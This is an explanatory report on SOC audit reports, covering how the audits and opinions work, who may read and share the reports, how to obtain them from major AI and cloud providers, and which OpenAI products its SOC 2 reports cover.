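# What SOC reports from major AI providers disclose and leave out

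## What a SOC report is and what the auditor gives an opinion on

A System and Organization Controls (SOC) report contains an independent accountant's opinion on the controls of a company that provides a service to other organizations. A control is a routine or mechanism that prevents or detects problems, such as a rule that two engineers must approve each change to live software, or an alarm that sounds when a backup fails. Organizations that buy cloud storage, payroll processing or access to an AI model hand over data and cannot see what happens to it. A SOC report gives them evidence from someone other than the seller. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all offer SOC reports for AI services.

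The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria and professional standards for SOC reports. Its *System and Organization Controls* describes SOC as a suite of services that certified public accountants may offer, so "a SOC report" can mean several things.

The SOC suite replaced an older standard that companies had come to use for the wrong purpose. Zeltser's *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox* recounts the history from a cybersecurity executive's viewpoint. In 1992 the AICPA issued SAS 70, a standard for auditors' reports on supplier controls that could affect customers' financial statements. Demand for these reports grew after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 led public companies to ask their suppliers for proof that their controls worked. Suppliers then began to market the reports as evidence of good security, although SAS 70 set no criteria for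 security or anything else and let suppliers choose which controls the auditor examined. In 2010 the AICPA replaced SAS 70 and split the work into three kinds of report.

### SOC 1, SOC 2 and SOC 3

SOC 1 reports keep the original purpose of covering controls that affect customers' financial reporting. Their main readers are the customers' financial auditors. A company that runs payroll for others would need one, because its mistakes end up in its customers' accounts.

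A SOC 2 report covers security and, if the provider chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. According to a comparison by KPMG, a provider writes its own control objectives for a SOC 1 report, while in a SOC 2 the auditor measures the controls against criteria the AICPA set in advance. Only people who know enough about the service to interpret a SOC 2 report may use it. A SOC 3 report covers the same subjects in a short form that the provider may give to anyone. It contains the auditor's opinion but leaves out the detailed account of tests and results.

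SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports come in two types. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls, as designed on a given date, would do their job if everyone followed them. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and the auditor has to describe the tests and their results. A company could obtain a Type 1 report for well-designed procedures and stop following them a month later. Google Cloud states in *SOC 2* that it issues only Type 2 reports, which it writes as "Type II".

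### What management puts forward

An examination starts with a set of written claims by the provider's management. The auditor's job is to establish whether those claims hold, not to search the company for problems in general.

The longest of these documents is the system description, in which management describes the infrastructure, software, procedures, people and data that make up the service under examination. The AICPA publishes separate criteria for what a description must contain. It proposed an update to them in November 2026, according to *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026).

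When management describes the system, it also sets the system boundary, which determines what the auditor will examine. A SOC 2 report generally covers one or more systems, not the whole company. An AI company could therefore include its business interface and leave out a consumer app or a research cluster, and the report would still be proper. Zeltser considers this a structural weakness because providers have an incentive to exclude their weakest processes. Zeltser suggests that buyers ask which systems the provider left out and compare the boundary with what they use.

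Providers also rely on their own suppliers, such as cloud hosts. The standards call these suppliers subservice organizations. Management can include a supplier's controls in the description (the "inclusive method") or leave them out (the "carve-out method"). Under the carve-out method, the auditor's opinion does not cover the supplier's controls, so a customer who wants assurance about them needs the supplier's own report.

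AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) defines service commitments as declarations that management makes to customers about how a system will perform. Management may make them in contracts, service level agreements or public statements such as a privacy notice. It may make some commitments to every customer and negotiate others with individual customers. System requirements describe how the system has to function for the provider to keep its commitments, obey relevant laws and follow industry guidelines.

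These promises determine what the controls have to achieve. Many of the AICPA's criteria end with the words "to meet the entity's objectives". One of them, CC6.4, requires an organization to restrict physical access to data centres and similar places to authorized staff. In a SOC 2 examination, "objectives" means the provider's own commitments and system requirements. So a provider that promises to delete data after 30 days and one that promises to delete it after five years can satisfy the same criterion, and the auditor does not judge whether either promise is a good one.

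Vague commitments therefore weaken a report. In 2022 the AICPA revised its guidance to stress that management should describe its principal commitments in enough detail for a reader to understand them. The accounting firm EY summarized the change in *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) and added that merely pointing to a description published elsewhere is often not enough.

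### The five categories and their criteria

Management also chooses the categories. There are five, and each has its own place in the AICPA's list of outcomes, the trust services criteria.

| Category | What the controls should achieve | Criteria that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protect information and systems against unauthorized access, disclosure and damage | 33 common criteria |
| Availability | Keep the service and its data accessible to the extent promised | Common criteria plus 3 |
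| Processing integrity | Make processing complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorized | Common criteria plus 5 |
| Confidentiality | Protect information designated as confidential, from collection to disposal | Common criteria plus 2 |
| Privacy | Collect, use, keep, disclose and dispose of personal information as promised | Common criteria plus 18 |

Confidentiality can apply to any sensitive information, including trade secrets and source code. Privacy concerns only personal information, but it also covers matters such as notice, consent and a person's right to see and correct their data.

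Falk's *The 5 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria Explained* describes security as the only compulsory category, which is right in practice. The AICPA's wording is slightly different, and an accountant may formally report on any category alone. But every report must apply the common criteria, which make up the whole security category. A report on availability, for example, must apply them as well as the three availability criteria. The other four categories are optional, and large providers do leave some out. Microsoft's *SOC 2 Type 2 overview* lists security, availability, processing integrity and confidentiality for its Azure cloud, but not privacy. A provider can also add material from other frameworks. Microsoft combines its Azure examination with a cloud-security catalogue from the German government and another from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

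The current criteria are in AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria (With Revised Points of Focus – 2022)* (2023). Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* lists 61 of them, including 33 common criteria. The AICPA took 17 of the common criteria from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), whose general framework for internal control many companies already use for their financial controls. These 17 concern matters such as board independence, staff competence and risk assessment. The other 16 are closer to what most people would expect of a security audit. They cover access to systems, day-to-day operations, software changes, and risks from business disruption and suppliers. AuditDSS, a database of regulations, also lists 33 common criteria but gives 16 for privacy instead of 18, for a total of 59.

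The AICPA lists several points of focus under each criterion to guide how it is applied, but only the criterion is a requirement. The first common criterion, CC1.1, is "The entity demonstrates a commitment to integrity and ethical values." Its points of focus include whether directors set an example, whether the company has standards of conduct, and whether it considers contractors when writing them. Management may adapt a point of focus or replace it with something that suits the company better, and neither management nor the auditor has to assess whether the company addresses every one.

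In 2022 the AICPA added points of focus on software patches and, because of the rise in ransomware, on threats to the recovery of data, but it left the 2017 criteria unchanged. Providers still had good reason to review their controls, as EY advised. The AICPA has since proposed a new set of criteria, which would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, according to Umesh (2026) in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*.

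Even the criteria leave the provider a lot of freedom. In a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the AICPA (2022) said that they are "outcome-based" and do not require a specific array of controls. An organization works out what it has to achieve, identifies the threats to those goals, estimates their likelihood and severity, and then designs controls that reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Two providers may protect the same kind of data in quite different ways and both meet the criterion, so a customer who knows only that a provider has a SOC 2 report knows which outcomes the auditor considered, but not which controls the provider used to achieve them.

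### What the auditor does

Management now signs a written assertion. According to a table on the US Department of Labor's website, *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, the assertion in a Type 2 examination has three parts:

1. The description presents the system as it really existed during the period, in accordance with the AICPA's description criteria.
2. The controls in the description were suitably designed to provide reasonable assurance that the provider met its service commitments and system requirements, judged by the trust services criteria for the chosen categories.
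3. The controls operated effectively throughout the period, to the same end.

The auditor gives an opinion on only these three claims. In a Type 1 examination, the opinion leaves out the third claim and covers the first two as of a single date.

To reach the opinion, the auditor interviews staff, inspects records and settings, watches people carry out procedures and sometimes repeats a control to see whether it gives the same result. If a control operates hundreds of times a year, the auditor normally tests a sample. The AICPA's attestation standards govern this work, along with other engagements in which an accountant reports on something other than financial statements. The AICPA is also revising these standards, and *AICPA Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Updates to Attestation Standards* (Bramwell, 2026) reported on a draft in February 2026.

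"Reasonable assurance" has two slightly different meanings in this process. Controls need only provide reasonable assurance that the provider keeps its commitments, because no affordable set of controls removes every risk. The auditor also seeks reasonable assurance that the opinion is right, which means a high level of confidence but not certainty, since a sample can miss a failure and dishonest employees can work together to defeat a control. A company may therefore suffer a breach during a period covered by a favourable report even if the auditor made no mistake. The AICPA acknowledged in its letter to the Commission that it is "not possible to guarantee breach prevention".

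How much confidence an opinion deserves also depends on who gives it. The auditor must be independent of the provider, and an accountant who designs or installs a client's information systems may put that independence at risk. But the provider selects the auditor. Zeltser argues that rigour suffers because firms win repeat business by working quickly and keeping clients satisfied. The AICPA requires peer reviewers to examine firms' SOC work, though Zeltser knows of no firm that has been disciplined for a lax examination. The AICPA says it is looking into anonymous allegations about a vendor of SOC compliance services and will act against members found to have broken professional standards. Google Cloud publicly names its auditors, Ernst & Young and Coalfire, so customers can at least consider their reputation.

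### An example: deleting prompts after 30 days

Suppose an AI provider promises in its standard contract to delete customers' prompts within 30 days. That promise is a service commitment, and it falls under confidentiality, which the AICPA defines to include the "final disposition and removal" of information from the provider's control. Criterion C1.2 covers disposing of confidential information in line with the provider's objectives, and the objective here is to delete prompts within 30 days.

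To keep the promise, the provider runs a nightly program that deletes all prompts more than 25 days old. If the program fails, it alerts the engineer on duty, who must open a ticket and rerun the program the next morning. Management writes both controls into the system description and asserts that they worked from 1 January to 31 December.

The auditor first checks the design by reading the program's settings to confirm the 25-day limit, tracing which databases it reaches, and asking whether copies of the prompts are stored anywhere else, such as in error logs or backups. For a Type 1 report, the auditor also confirms that the provider has put the program into use, and stops there. For a Type 2 report, the auditor then picks 40 nights from across the year and checks the program's records for each.

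The program ran on 39 of those nights. On the remaining night it failed, the engineer missed the alert, and nobody opened a ticket. The next night's run cleared the backlog. The auditor records an exception because a control did not work as management had described it. But the delay was only one day and the provider had allowed a margin of several, so customers' prompts were still deleted within 30 days. If further checks turn up nothing worse, the auditor can conclude that the controls met the criterion. The auditor lists the exception in the detailed results of the SOC 2 report and still gives a favourable opinion.

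### Four possible opinions

The favourable opinion in this example is unqualified ("unmodified" in the attestation standards). It means that management's three claims hold in all material respects, where "material" means important enough to influence the decisions of people who rely on the report. An auditor can give an unqualified opinion despite finding exceptions, such as the missed alert.

If the nightly program had never reached one of the provider's backup stores, and prompts had stayed there for 90 days, the provider would have broken its promise, and the program would have been badly designed from the start. The auditor would probably give a qualified opinion, meaning that the provider's claims hold except those about deletion. Readers could still rely on the other claims.

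An auditor gives an adverse opinion when failures are both material and pervasive. If the auditor found that the provider also left former employees' accounts open and ignored its own security alarms, an "except for" might have to exclude too much to make sense, and the auditor would state that the claims do not hold. If the provider kept no records of the nightly program or of much else, so that the auditor had nothing to test, the auditor can disclaim, which means declining to give any opinion. The AICPA's guide for auditors includes an *Illustrative Service Auditor's Report for a Type 2 Examination* for cases in which a limit on the scope of the work prevents an opinion.

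All four outcomes produce a SOC 2 report, so even a provider with an adverse opinion can truthfully tell customers that it "has a SOC 2". This is one reason to ask for the opinion itself.

### Why "SOC 2 certified" is a misnomer

In a SOC 2 examination, which is a type of attestation, an accountant gives a professional opinion on management's claims about one system over one period. There is no pass mark and no certificate, although companies often describe themselves as "SOC 2 certified". In a certification scheme, by contrast, such as the one for the international security standard ISO 27001, a certification body checks an organization against a set of requirements and issues a certificate if it meets them. Control Institute's *Attestation Standards* makes the same distinction in its glossary and adds that the opinion does not guarantee that a provider has no security problems.

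Suppliers made the same error with SAS 70, the predecessor of SOC 2, when they called themselves "SAS 70 certified". Zeltser reports that the research firm Gartner called the widespread misuse of that standard "deceptive and harmful". SOC 2 corrected SAS 70's worst faults by setting fixed criteria and requiring management to put its claims in writing. But as cheap compliance software spread, Zeltser writes, many companies came to treat the SOC 2 report as a formality, much as they had treated its predecessor.

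A SOC 2 report is not a finding of legal compliance. Accountants generally do not use the trust services criteria to report on whether a company has complied with laws, regulations or contracts. An accountant's opinion on that requires a separate engagement under a different section of the attestation standards.

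## Who may read the reports and how to get them

The auditor writes a SOC 2 report for a limited group of readers and names them at the end of the opinion. Outsiders rarely see this list, but METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has put its report online. *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) covers the platform on which METR runs its tests.

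### The restricted-use paragraph

METR's auditor, Insight Assurance, ends its opinion with a paragraph headed "Restricted Use". The report is "intended solely for the information and use of" these groups, which the paragraph calls the specified parties:

- METR's management
- user entities, the standard term for customers that use the system
- business partners that face risks from their dealings with the system
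- practitioners, such as accountants, who work for those customers and partners
- prospective customers and business partners
- regulators

The paragraph then lists what these readers should already understand. The list covers the service, how it interacts with customers and other parties, the limits of internal controls, the trust services criteria, and the risks that the controls address. It also includes the fact that the provider's controls work only if others do their part. For example, a cloud host has to secure its buildings, and customers have to close the accounts of staff who leave.

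In METR's report, the words "who have sufficient knowledge and understanding" come directly after "regulators", so a reader could think the condition applies only to regulators. The table in *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* applies it to all the specified parties.

The wording for a Type 2 report is slightly different. *Why You Can’t Freely Share Your SOC 2 Report*, by the audit firm Sensiba, prints the standard version. That wording includes anyone who was a customer "during some or all of the period", so a company that cancelled its subscription halfway through the year may still use the report. The restriction also explicitly covers the auditor's tests and their results.

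Auditors do not intend SOC 2 reports for journalists, academic researchers or members of the public unless they also belong to one of the listed groups, for instance because their university is thinking of buying the service.

### The auditor's restriction and the provider's confidentiality terms

The auditor restricts who should use a SOC 2 report. Separately, the provider usually requires readers to sign a non-disclosure agreement, a contract in which they promise to keep the contents confidential.

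PCAOB's *AT Section 101* explains the reasoning behind the auditor's restriction. It is an older version of the AICPA's attestation standards, kept on the website of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US body that oversees listed companies' auditors. An accountant must restrict a report if, for example, only a limited number of people are likely to understand the criteria, and may choose to restrict any other report. One reason to do so is that people may misunderstand a report read out of context. The accountant should consider telling the client that a restricted report is not meant for wider distribution, but is "not responsible for controlling a client's distribution" of it. The AICPA has since rewritten its standards, but the last sentence of METR's paragraph still follows the older model text almost word for word.

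The auditor's restriction is a warning that only the specified parties should rely on the report. It does not make the report secret or prevent the provider from handing out copies. Anyone else who relies on the report would probably have a weak case for blaming the auditor if it misled them.

A non-disclosure agreement, by contrast, protects the provider's information. It can forbid a reader from sharing the report or using it for anything except deciding whether to buy the service. The provider can enforce, change or drop these terms. Schellman's *SOC 2 vs. SOC 3 Explained* (2022), a guide by another audit firm, mentions that such agreements may bind readers of a SOC 2 report, in addition to the restriction in the report itself.

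A customer who is a specified party may still have to sign an agreement before the provider releases the report, and signing that agreement does not make a journalist a specified party. METR chose to reveal its own information, but in the last paragraph of the opinion, the auditor still tells most people who download the report not to use it.

### Why anyone may read a SOC 3

A SOC 3 is a "general use" report, meaning the auditor does not restrict it to specified parties. It is much less detailed than a SOC 2 report, so uninformed readers are less likely to misinterpret it and attackers can find less in it to exploit. Microsoft's *System and Organization Controls (SOC) 3* states that companies can distribute these reports freely.

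Providers do not have to publish a SOC 3 report, or even order one. According to Schellman, a SOC 3 requires a SOC 2 examination, but a company that has paid for the examination can add a SOC 3 at minimal cost. Schellman sells both, so it has an interest in recommending the pair. If it is right about the cost, though, expense is probably not why a provider with a SOC 2 report offers no SOC 3.

### How to get each provider's reports

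Most large providers distribute their reports through a trust portal, a website for compliance documents that is partly public and partly restricted to approved users. The table shows access arrangements as of late 2026.

| Provider | Where to get the SOC 2 report | What the reader needs | Is a current SOC 3 public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trust Portal | An active portal account | OpenAI names none; an outside tracker listed one in June 2026 |
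| Anthropic | Trust Portal | A request for a copy | Anthropic lists none |
| Google Cloud | Compliance Reports Manager | Customer access; for some products, contact with sales or support | Google calls it public but sends customers to the same portal |
| Microsoft | Service Trust Portal | A subscription or free trial, and acceptance of a non-disclosure agreement | Yes, for Azure |
| Amazon Web Services | AWS Artifact | An AWS account and a non-disclosure agreement | Yes, on the AWS website |

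**OpenAI.** The most recent SOC 2 report on OpenAI's Trust Portal covers July 2025 to June 2026. Customers with active accounts can find it under "Compliance". People without an account can view OpenAI's ISO 27001 certificate, but not the SOC 2 report.

It is less clear whether OpenAI has a SOC 3. The portal's announcements do not mention one, and neither does OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), which lists the company's audit programmes. However, StackPosture's *OpenAI*, a page on a site that tracks companies' security credentials, recorded in June 2026 that people could download a public SOC 3 from the portal. OpenAI may offer the report without advertising it, or the page may be wrong. A reader who needs a SOC 3 can check the portal's document list and, if it is not there, ask OpenAI.

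**Anthropic.** For its commercial products, Anthropic lists SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2 reports, along with certificates for ISO 27001 and for ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI systems. It invites readers to request copies through its Trust Portal. It does not list a SOC 3, so the public has no Anthropic SOC report to look up, although an unlisted one may exist.

**Google.** Customers can download the main SOC 2 report for Google Cloud and Google Workspace (Google's office software) from the Compliance Reports Manager. They have to get the separate reports for a few products, such as the security business Mandiant, from sales or support staff.

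Google Cloud's *SOC 3* calls the shorter report public but tells customers to request it through the same portal. Google Maps Platform's *SSAE 18 / ISAE 3402 Type II* directs people without an account to the sales team. An earlier SOC 3, Google's *GCP SOC3 Report Fall 2019* (2019), covers the year to October 2019 and is available in full on one of the company's public servers. Readers can try the Compliance Reports Manager first for the current SOC 3, but may have to log in.

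**Microsoft.** Microsoft requires a subscription or a free trial account to download the SOC 2 report for Office 365, and attributes this rule to AICPA requirements. The standard restricted-use paragraph does not mention accounts, but it includes prospective customers among the permitted users, and a free trial is a simple way for people to show that they are prospective customers.

Microsoft requires users to sign in with an organization's account and accept its Non-Disclosure Agreement for Compliance Materials before they can open protected files on the Service Trust Portal. Some documents are open only to people with certain roles, such as compliance administrator or security reader, so an ordinary employee may have to ask a colleague for them. Microsoft promises to keep each document available for at least 12 months or until a new version replaces it, so anyone who needs evidence about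 a particular year is safer saving the report at the time. None of these conditions apply to the Azure SOC 3 report, which is public and also covers Dynamics 365, Power Platform and some Microsoft 365 services.

**Amazon.** Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, provides SOC reports through a self-service portal called AWS Artifact. According to AWS's *SOC*, customers need a non-disclosure agreement to read the SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports, while the SOC 3 is on the public website. AWS says the SOC 3 is meant to give assurance "without disclosing AWS internal information". The spring 2026 editions cover April 2025 to March 2026, according to *Spring 2026 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* (Bajwa, Jain and Murphy, 2026). AWS normally issues the next set in late November, so newer reports may be available by December.

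Under their published access rules, the providers check who readers are and what they have agreed to, but none tests whether readers understand internal controls or the trust services criteria. Readers have to judge for themselves whether they have the knowledge the auditor expects.

### How a report travels down a supply chain

Many organizations use an AI model without buying it from the company that runs it. Suppose a hospital buys customer-service software from Salesforce, and the software sends some requests to Azure OpenAI, the Microsoft service that hosts OpenAI's models. If Salesforce's SOC report leaves out Microsoft's controls, the hospital needs Microsoft's report too, but it may have no contract with Microsoft.

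Salesforce offers Microsoft's *SOC 2 Report* for Azure OpenAI on its own compliance site, but on Microsoft's terms. An employee who opens the report accepts those terms for their whole company and confirms that they have the authority to do so. The company may use the report only to evaluate Azure OpenAI for its own use or that of its affiliates. It may show the report only to employees who need it for that purpose and have signed confidentiality agreements.

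The report can therefore go from Microsoft to Salesforce and from Salesforce to the hospital, but the hospital may not give it to a patient group or another supplier without Microsoft's written consent. If a court orders the hospital to hand it over, the hospital may comply, but it must warn Microsoft first where the law allows. If Microsoft wants to contest the order, the hospital must help at Microsoft's expense. Microsoft can enforce all these terms against the hospital as if it had signed the agreement itself.

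The terms do not cover facts that are already public or that the hospital learned independently. The hospital could still tell its patients that Microsoft has a SOC 2 report, because Microsoft says so openly, but not about an exception it had read about only in the report.

A copy obtained through a supplier may also be out of date. Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report* for OpenAI's own service applies nearly identical terms in OpenAI's name. The copy Salesforce offers covers January to June 2025, while OpenAI's portal has a report for the full year after that. A company that gets a report through a supplier should compare the report's dates with those on the original provider's site.

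Where a provider has not made such an arrangement, customers can struggle to find out whether they may pass a report on. On a Google forum, a Google Cloud customer asked how to share Google's SOC 2 report with a customer of their own, after sales chats and calls had not answered the question. Another user replied that the reports were not sensitive and that anyone could get them by logging in. But a Google representative later said that customers could download the reports if they already had a non-disclosure agreement that let them share them, and that others should ask their sales representative to arrange one. Several people then wrote that they did not know who their sales representative was or had received no reply.

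AWS customers have had the same problem. The software company Revenera sends its customers to AWS for the report. Revenera's *Where can users find Amazon Web Services (AWS) security documents* explains that AWS watermarks each copy with the account that downloaded it and does not permit sharing outside that account. *Share SOC Type 2 report with clients*, an answer on AWS's own question site, is less absolute and refers customers to the terms on the first page of each report. Those terms set out whether and when customers may share the report, so they are the better guide for someone who already has it.

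### Should the reports be public?

The usual argument for secrecy is that a SOC 2 report would help attackers and competitors. Sensiba points out that the report contains a detailed description of the system and a list of controls, often with proprietary information. METR's report, for example, names the products METR uses to manage passwords, employee devices, logins and source code, and the parts of AWS on which the platform runs. An attacker could use those names to write a convincing fake message from one of METR's suppliers. A Type 2 report could help an attacker even more, because it also shows which controls failed during the period.

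METR published its SOC 2 report even though it holds confidential information about AI models that their developers have not released. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) also describes some of its precautions, such as using codenames for unreleased models even when everyone in the conversation knows which model is meant. This is good evidence that an organization with valuable secrets can publish a SOC 2 report. But it is only one case, and publishing was easier for METR than it would be for OpenAI or Google, because METR has about 30 staff and its report is a Type 1, which contains no test results.

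Restricting access to the reports also protects less than it seems to, because anyone with a suitable account who accepts the terms may be able to get one, and an attacker would probably not worry about breaking a non-disclosure agreement. Watermarks and download records help a provider trace a leak, but only after it has happened. Full copies of cloud providers' restricted reports end up on other companies' public websites. Copies found this way may be old or incomplete, and people who use them are ignoring the auditor's restriction and possibly the provider's legal rights.

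Another argument is that people without the right background would misread the reports, and this is a real danger. Microsoft tells customers that most examinations produce some observations about specific controls and calls this outcome "expected." A newspaper could accurately report that auditors had found a dozen failures at an AI company and still mislead its readers, if all twelve were minor and the auditor gave a favourable opinion.

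Restricting who can read a SOC 2 report prevents some misunderstandings but makes others more likely, because people who know that the report exists have to guess what is in it. OpenAI says publicly that an independent auditor has evaluated its products "to confirm that our controls align with industry standards". Someone without access to the report cannot see whether the opinion was qualified, which controls failed or what the auditor left out.

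Restricted access to the reports hurts researchers who want to compare AI companies' controls, journalists who investigate a breach and consumers who wonder about their data. Confidentiality terms like those on Salesforce's site add to the problem by preventing people who have read the reports from sharing what they contain. A customer's security specialist may notice that a provider's advertising goes beyond what its auditor examined, but cannot publish the passage that proves it.

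Even people who are entitled to a report sometimes have trouble getting one. In a forum thread called *SOC 2 Type 2 Report*, an employee of the University of California, Davis, asked for the report on Looker, a Google data-analysis product. The university needed it for a risk assessment, but none of the staff involved could get into Google's portal. Other users suggested asking an account manager or support. Smaller customers, such as a charity or a local newspaper, may not have an account manager.

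The case for restriction is strongest for the detailed controls and test results. It is much weaker for the auditor's opinion, the period covered and a general description of the system, which a provider can publish in a SOC 3, as Microsoft and Amazon do, without giving attackers a list of its controls. The AICPA also designed a general-use report, SOC for Cybersecurity, for investors, analysts and others who are not customers. According to the *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, this report normally covers an organization's whole cybersecurity programme, and management has to include controls that suppliers carry out on the organization's behalf. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists such a report among its credentials.

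## Which OpenAI and Anthropic products are covered

The most reliable statement of what a SOC 2 report covers is in the report itself, where the auditor names the system near the start of the opinion and management's description then sets out its parts. The opinion on METR, for instance, covers a "Production Inspect Action Platform", not METR as a whole. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the equivalent passages behind their trust portals, so outsiders have to infer the scope from product lists, help articles and security pages, which do not always agree. Dated product lists and statements about a particular report are usually better evidence than general statements about the company or its "practices".

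### OpenAI's product matrix

The 28 July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Product compliance status* page lists the status of eight enterprise products under three audit programmes: SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 27701 (an international standard for managing personal data).

Six of the products have ticks in all three columns: ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT for Education, ChatGPT for Healthcare, ChatGPT for Teachers, Codex (an assistant for programming and other work) and the API Platform, which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. ChatGPT Business, a shared workspace for companies, has only two ticks, as does OpenAI Presence, a platform for running customer-service and internal agents by voice or chat. Readers need the live page to see which cell is blank, because copying the matrix as plain text removes the gaps. A customer who pastes it into a purchasing file may be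 unable to tell which columns the two ticks belong to.

Based on other pages, ChatGPT Business almost certainly has the SOC 2 tick. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page listed it among the products whose infrastructure an independent auditor has evaluated. The previous SOC 2 report also covered ChatGPT Team, as the product was called until August 2025. The other tick is probably for ISO 27001, because the 2019 edition of ISO 27701 is an extension of that standard and an organization cannot be certified to the extension alone.

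By the same reasoning, Presence should have ISO 27001 and one other framework, but the other is harder to identify. The security page does not mention Presence. In its help article on Presence, OpenAI names no audit framework and tells customers that the documents for their own deployment are the definitive source on security and data handling. A customer considering Presence should therefore check that the SOC 2 report names it before relying on the report.

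The table compares three places in which OpenAI has said what its SOC 2 examinations cover.

| Product | Announcement of the 2025 report | Matrix, July 2026 | Security page, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| API Platform | Named | Ticked | Named |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Named | Ticked | Named |
| ChatGPT Edu, or "for Education" | Named | Ticked | Named |
| ChatGPT Business, formerly Team | Named | Two of three ticks, almost certainly including SOC 2 | Named |
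| ChatGPT for Healthcare | Not named | Ticked | Named |
| ChatGPT for Teachers | Not named | Ticked | Named |
| Codex | Not named | Ticked | Not named |
| OpenAI Presence | Not named | Two of three ticks, SOC 2 unconfirmed | Not named |
| Consumer ChatGPT plans | Not named | Not listed | Not named |

The matrix lists Codex as covered by the SOC 2 report, though someone who read only the security page would conclude that it isn't. The matrix is the better guide because OpenAI refers readers to it for the scope of the 2026 report.

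### What a tick means

OpenAI counts a product as in scope for a framework when the controls that auditors assess under that framework cover it. This definition is reasonable, but it does not mean that the auditor tested every product separately. Suppose OpenAI uses one procedure to approve changes to all its software, and the auditor samples 40 changes from the year: 30 to ChatGPT Enterprise, 10 to the API and none to Codex. Codex would still count as in scope because the procedure applies to it too.

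The key under the matrix is looser than the definition above it. A tick means "publicly supported or in scope", but OpenAI does not explain how a product could be publicly supported without being in scope. A blank means "not in scope or not applicable", so readers cannot tell whether the auditors left a product out or the framework does not apply to it.

A second matrix on the page covers two government products, ChatGPT FedRAMP and OpenAI API FedRAMP. Its columns are for FedRAMP, the US federal government's security programme for cloud services, and TX-RAMP, a similar programme in Texas. It has no SOC 2 column. OpenAI describes ChatGPT FedRAMP as a version of ChatGPT Enterprise with additional compliance. This suggests the same controls may apply, but a government buyer cannot confirm it from the matrix.

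### How OpenAI's scope grew

In July 2023 OpenAI claimed SOC 2 coverage for one product, its API. An archived copy of its *Security & privacy* page from that month describes the API as "SOC 2 Type 2 compliant" after an evaluation by an outside security auditor. ChatGPT was eight months old and already widely used, but OpenAI did not yet sell a version for large companies.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise on 28 August 2023, according to *Introducing ChatGPT Enterprise* (2023), and soon advertised it as SOC 2 compliant too. A later, undated copy of OpenAI's security page lists four products as covered by the company's SOC 2 Type 2 report: the API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Team and ChatGPT Edu. The copy must date from May 2024 or later, because ChatGPT Edu launched that month. The page mentions two categories, security and confidentiality. Other websites preserved this page and the July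 2023 one, so both copies are weaker evidence than OpenAI's current portal.

The portal is more exact about the report for the first half of 2025, which covered the same four products but four categories: security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. The 2026 report covers the same categories, and the matrix now lists four more products, though the SOC 2 tick for Presence is unconfirmed.

An examination of security and confidentiality must cover 35 of the AICPA's 61 criteria, by Open Security Architecture's count. The extra categories, availability and privacy, raise that number to 56, mostly because of privacy. The remaining five criteria belong to processing integrity, a category that OpenAI does not claim for any of its products.

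OpenAI has not updated all its wording to match. One paragraph of the October 2026 security page still refers to standards for "security and confidentiality", though the page lists all four categories a few lines later. The shorter phrase is probably left over from the older copy, which has almost the same wording. The portal's announcements are more reliable here because they describe particular reports.

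The longer product list may be a smaller change than it looks. ChatGPT for Teachers and ChatGPT for Healthcare are workspaces for particular professions, and OpenAI refers to "the infrastructure" behind all its business versions of ChatGPT, which suggests they share it. If they do, adding another version gives the auditor little new to examine. Codex is a more significant addition because it can write and run code as well as answer questions.

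OpenAI has also changed how it announces scope, which will make past scope harder to trace. For the 2025 report, it named the four products in the announcement. For the 2026 report, it links to the matrix, which shows the products "currently in scope". If OpenAI adds a product to the matrix in January 2027, a reader who follows the link may assume that the auditor examined that product for a report whose period ended in June 2026. Customers who need a record can save the matrix with the report and note the version number.

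### Products launched between reports

AI companies release products much faster than auditors report on them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI Presence connects AI agents to enterprise data with built-in guardrails* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched Presence on 22 July. The period covered by the latest SOC 2 report had ended three weeks earlier, but the matrix listed Presence by 28 July.

If SOC 2 is one of Presence's ticks, that could be legitimate, because OpenAI may have run Presence with a few customers before the launch or built it on systems that the auditor had already examined. But the auditor cannot have tested how controls worked for Presence after its public launch, because the report's period had ended by then. An examination of older products is also least likely to have covered the new parts of Presence, such as its connections to a customer's own business systems.

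The same question arose when ChatGPT Enterprise launched in 2023. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Enterprise, Touting Better Privacy for Business* reported that the product was SOC 2 compliant. A Type 2 report needs a period of operation, and ChatGPT Enterprise had only just gone on sale. OpenAI may have meant that the product used the same controls as the API. That would have been useful to know, but it is a weaker claim than saying an auditor had observed the controls working for ChatGPT Enterprise.

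Frontier is OpenAI's platform for companies that want to manage AI agents as "coworkers". OpenAI describes it as "aligned with" SOC 2 Type II and several ISO standards, and as built on the same compliance foundation as its other business services. "Aligned with" is a weaker claim than saying that a report covers the platform, because a company can align its practices with the trust services criteria without asking an accountant to check them. The July matrix does not list Frontier.

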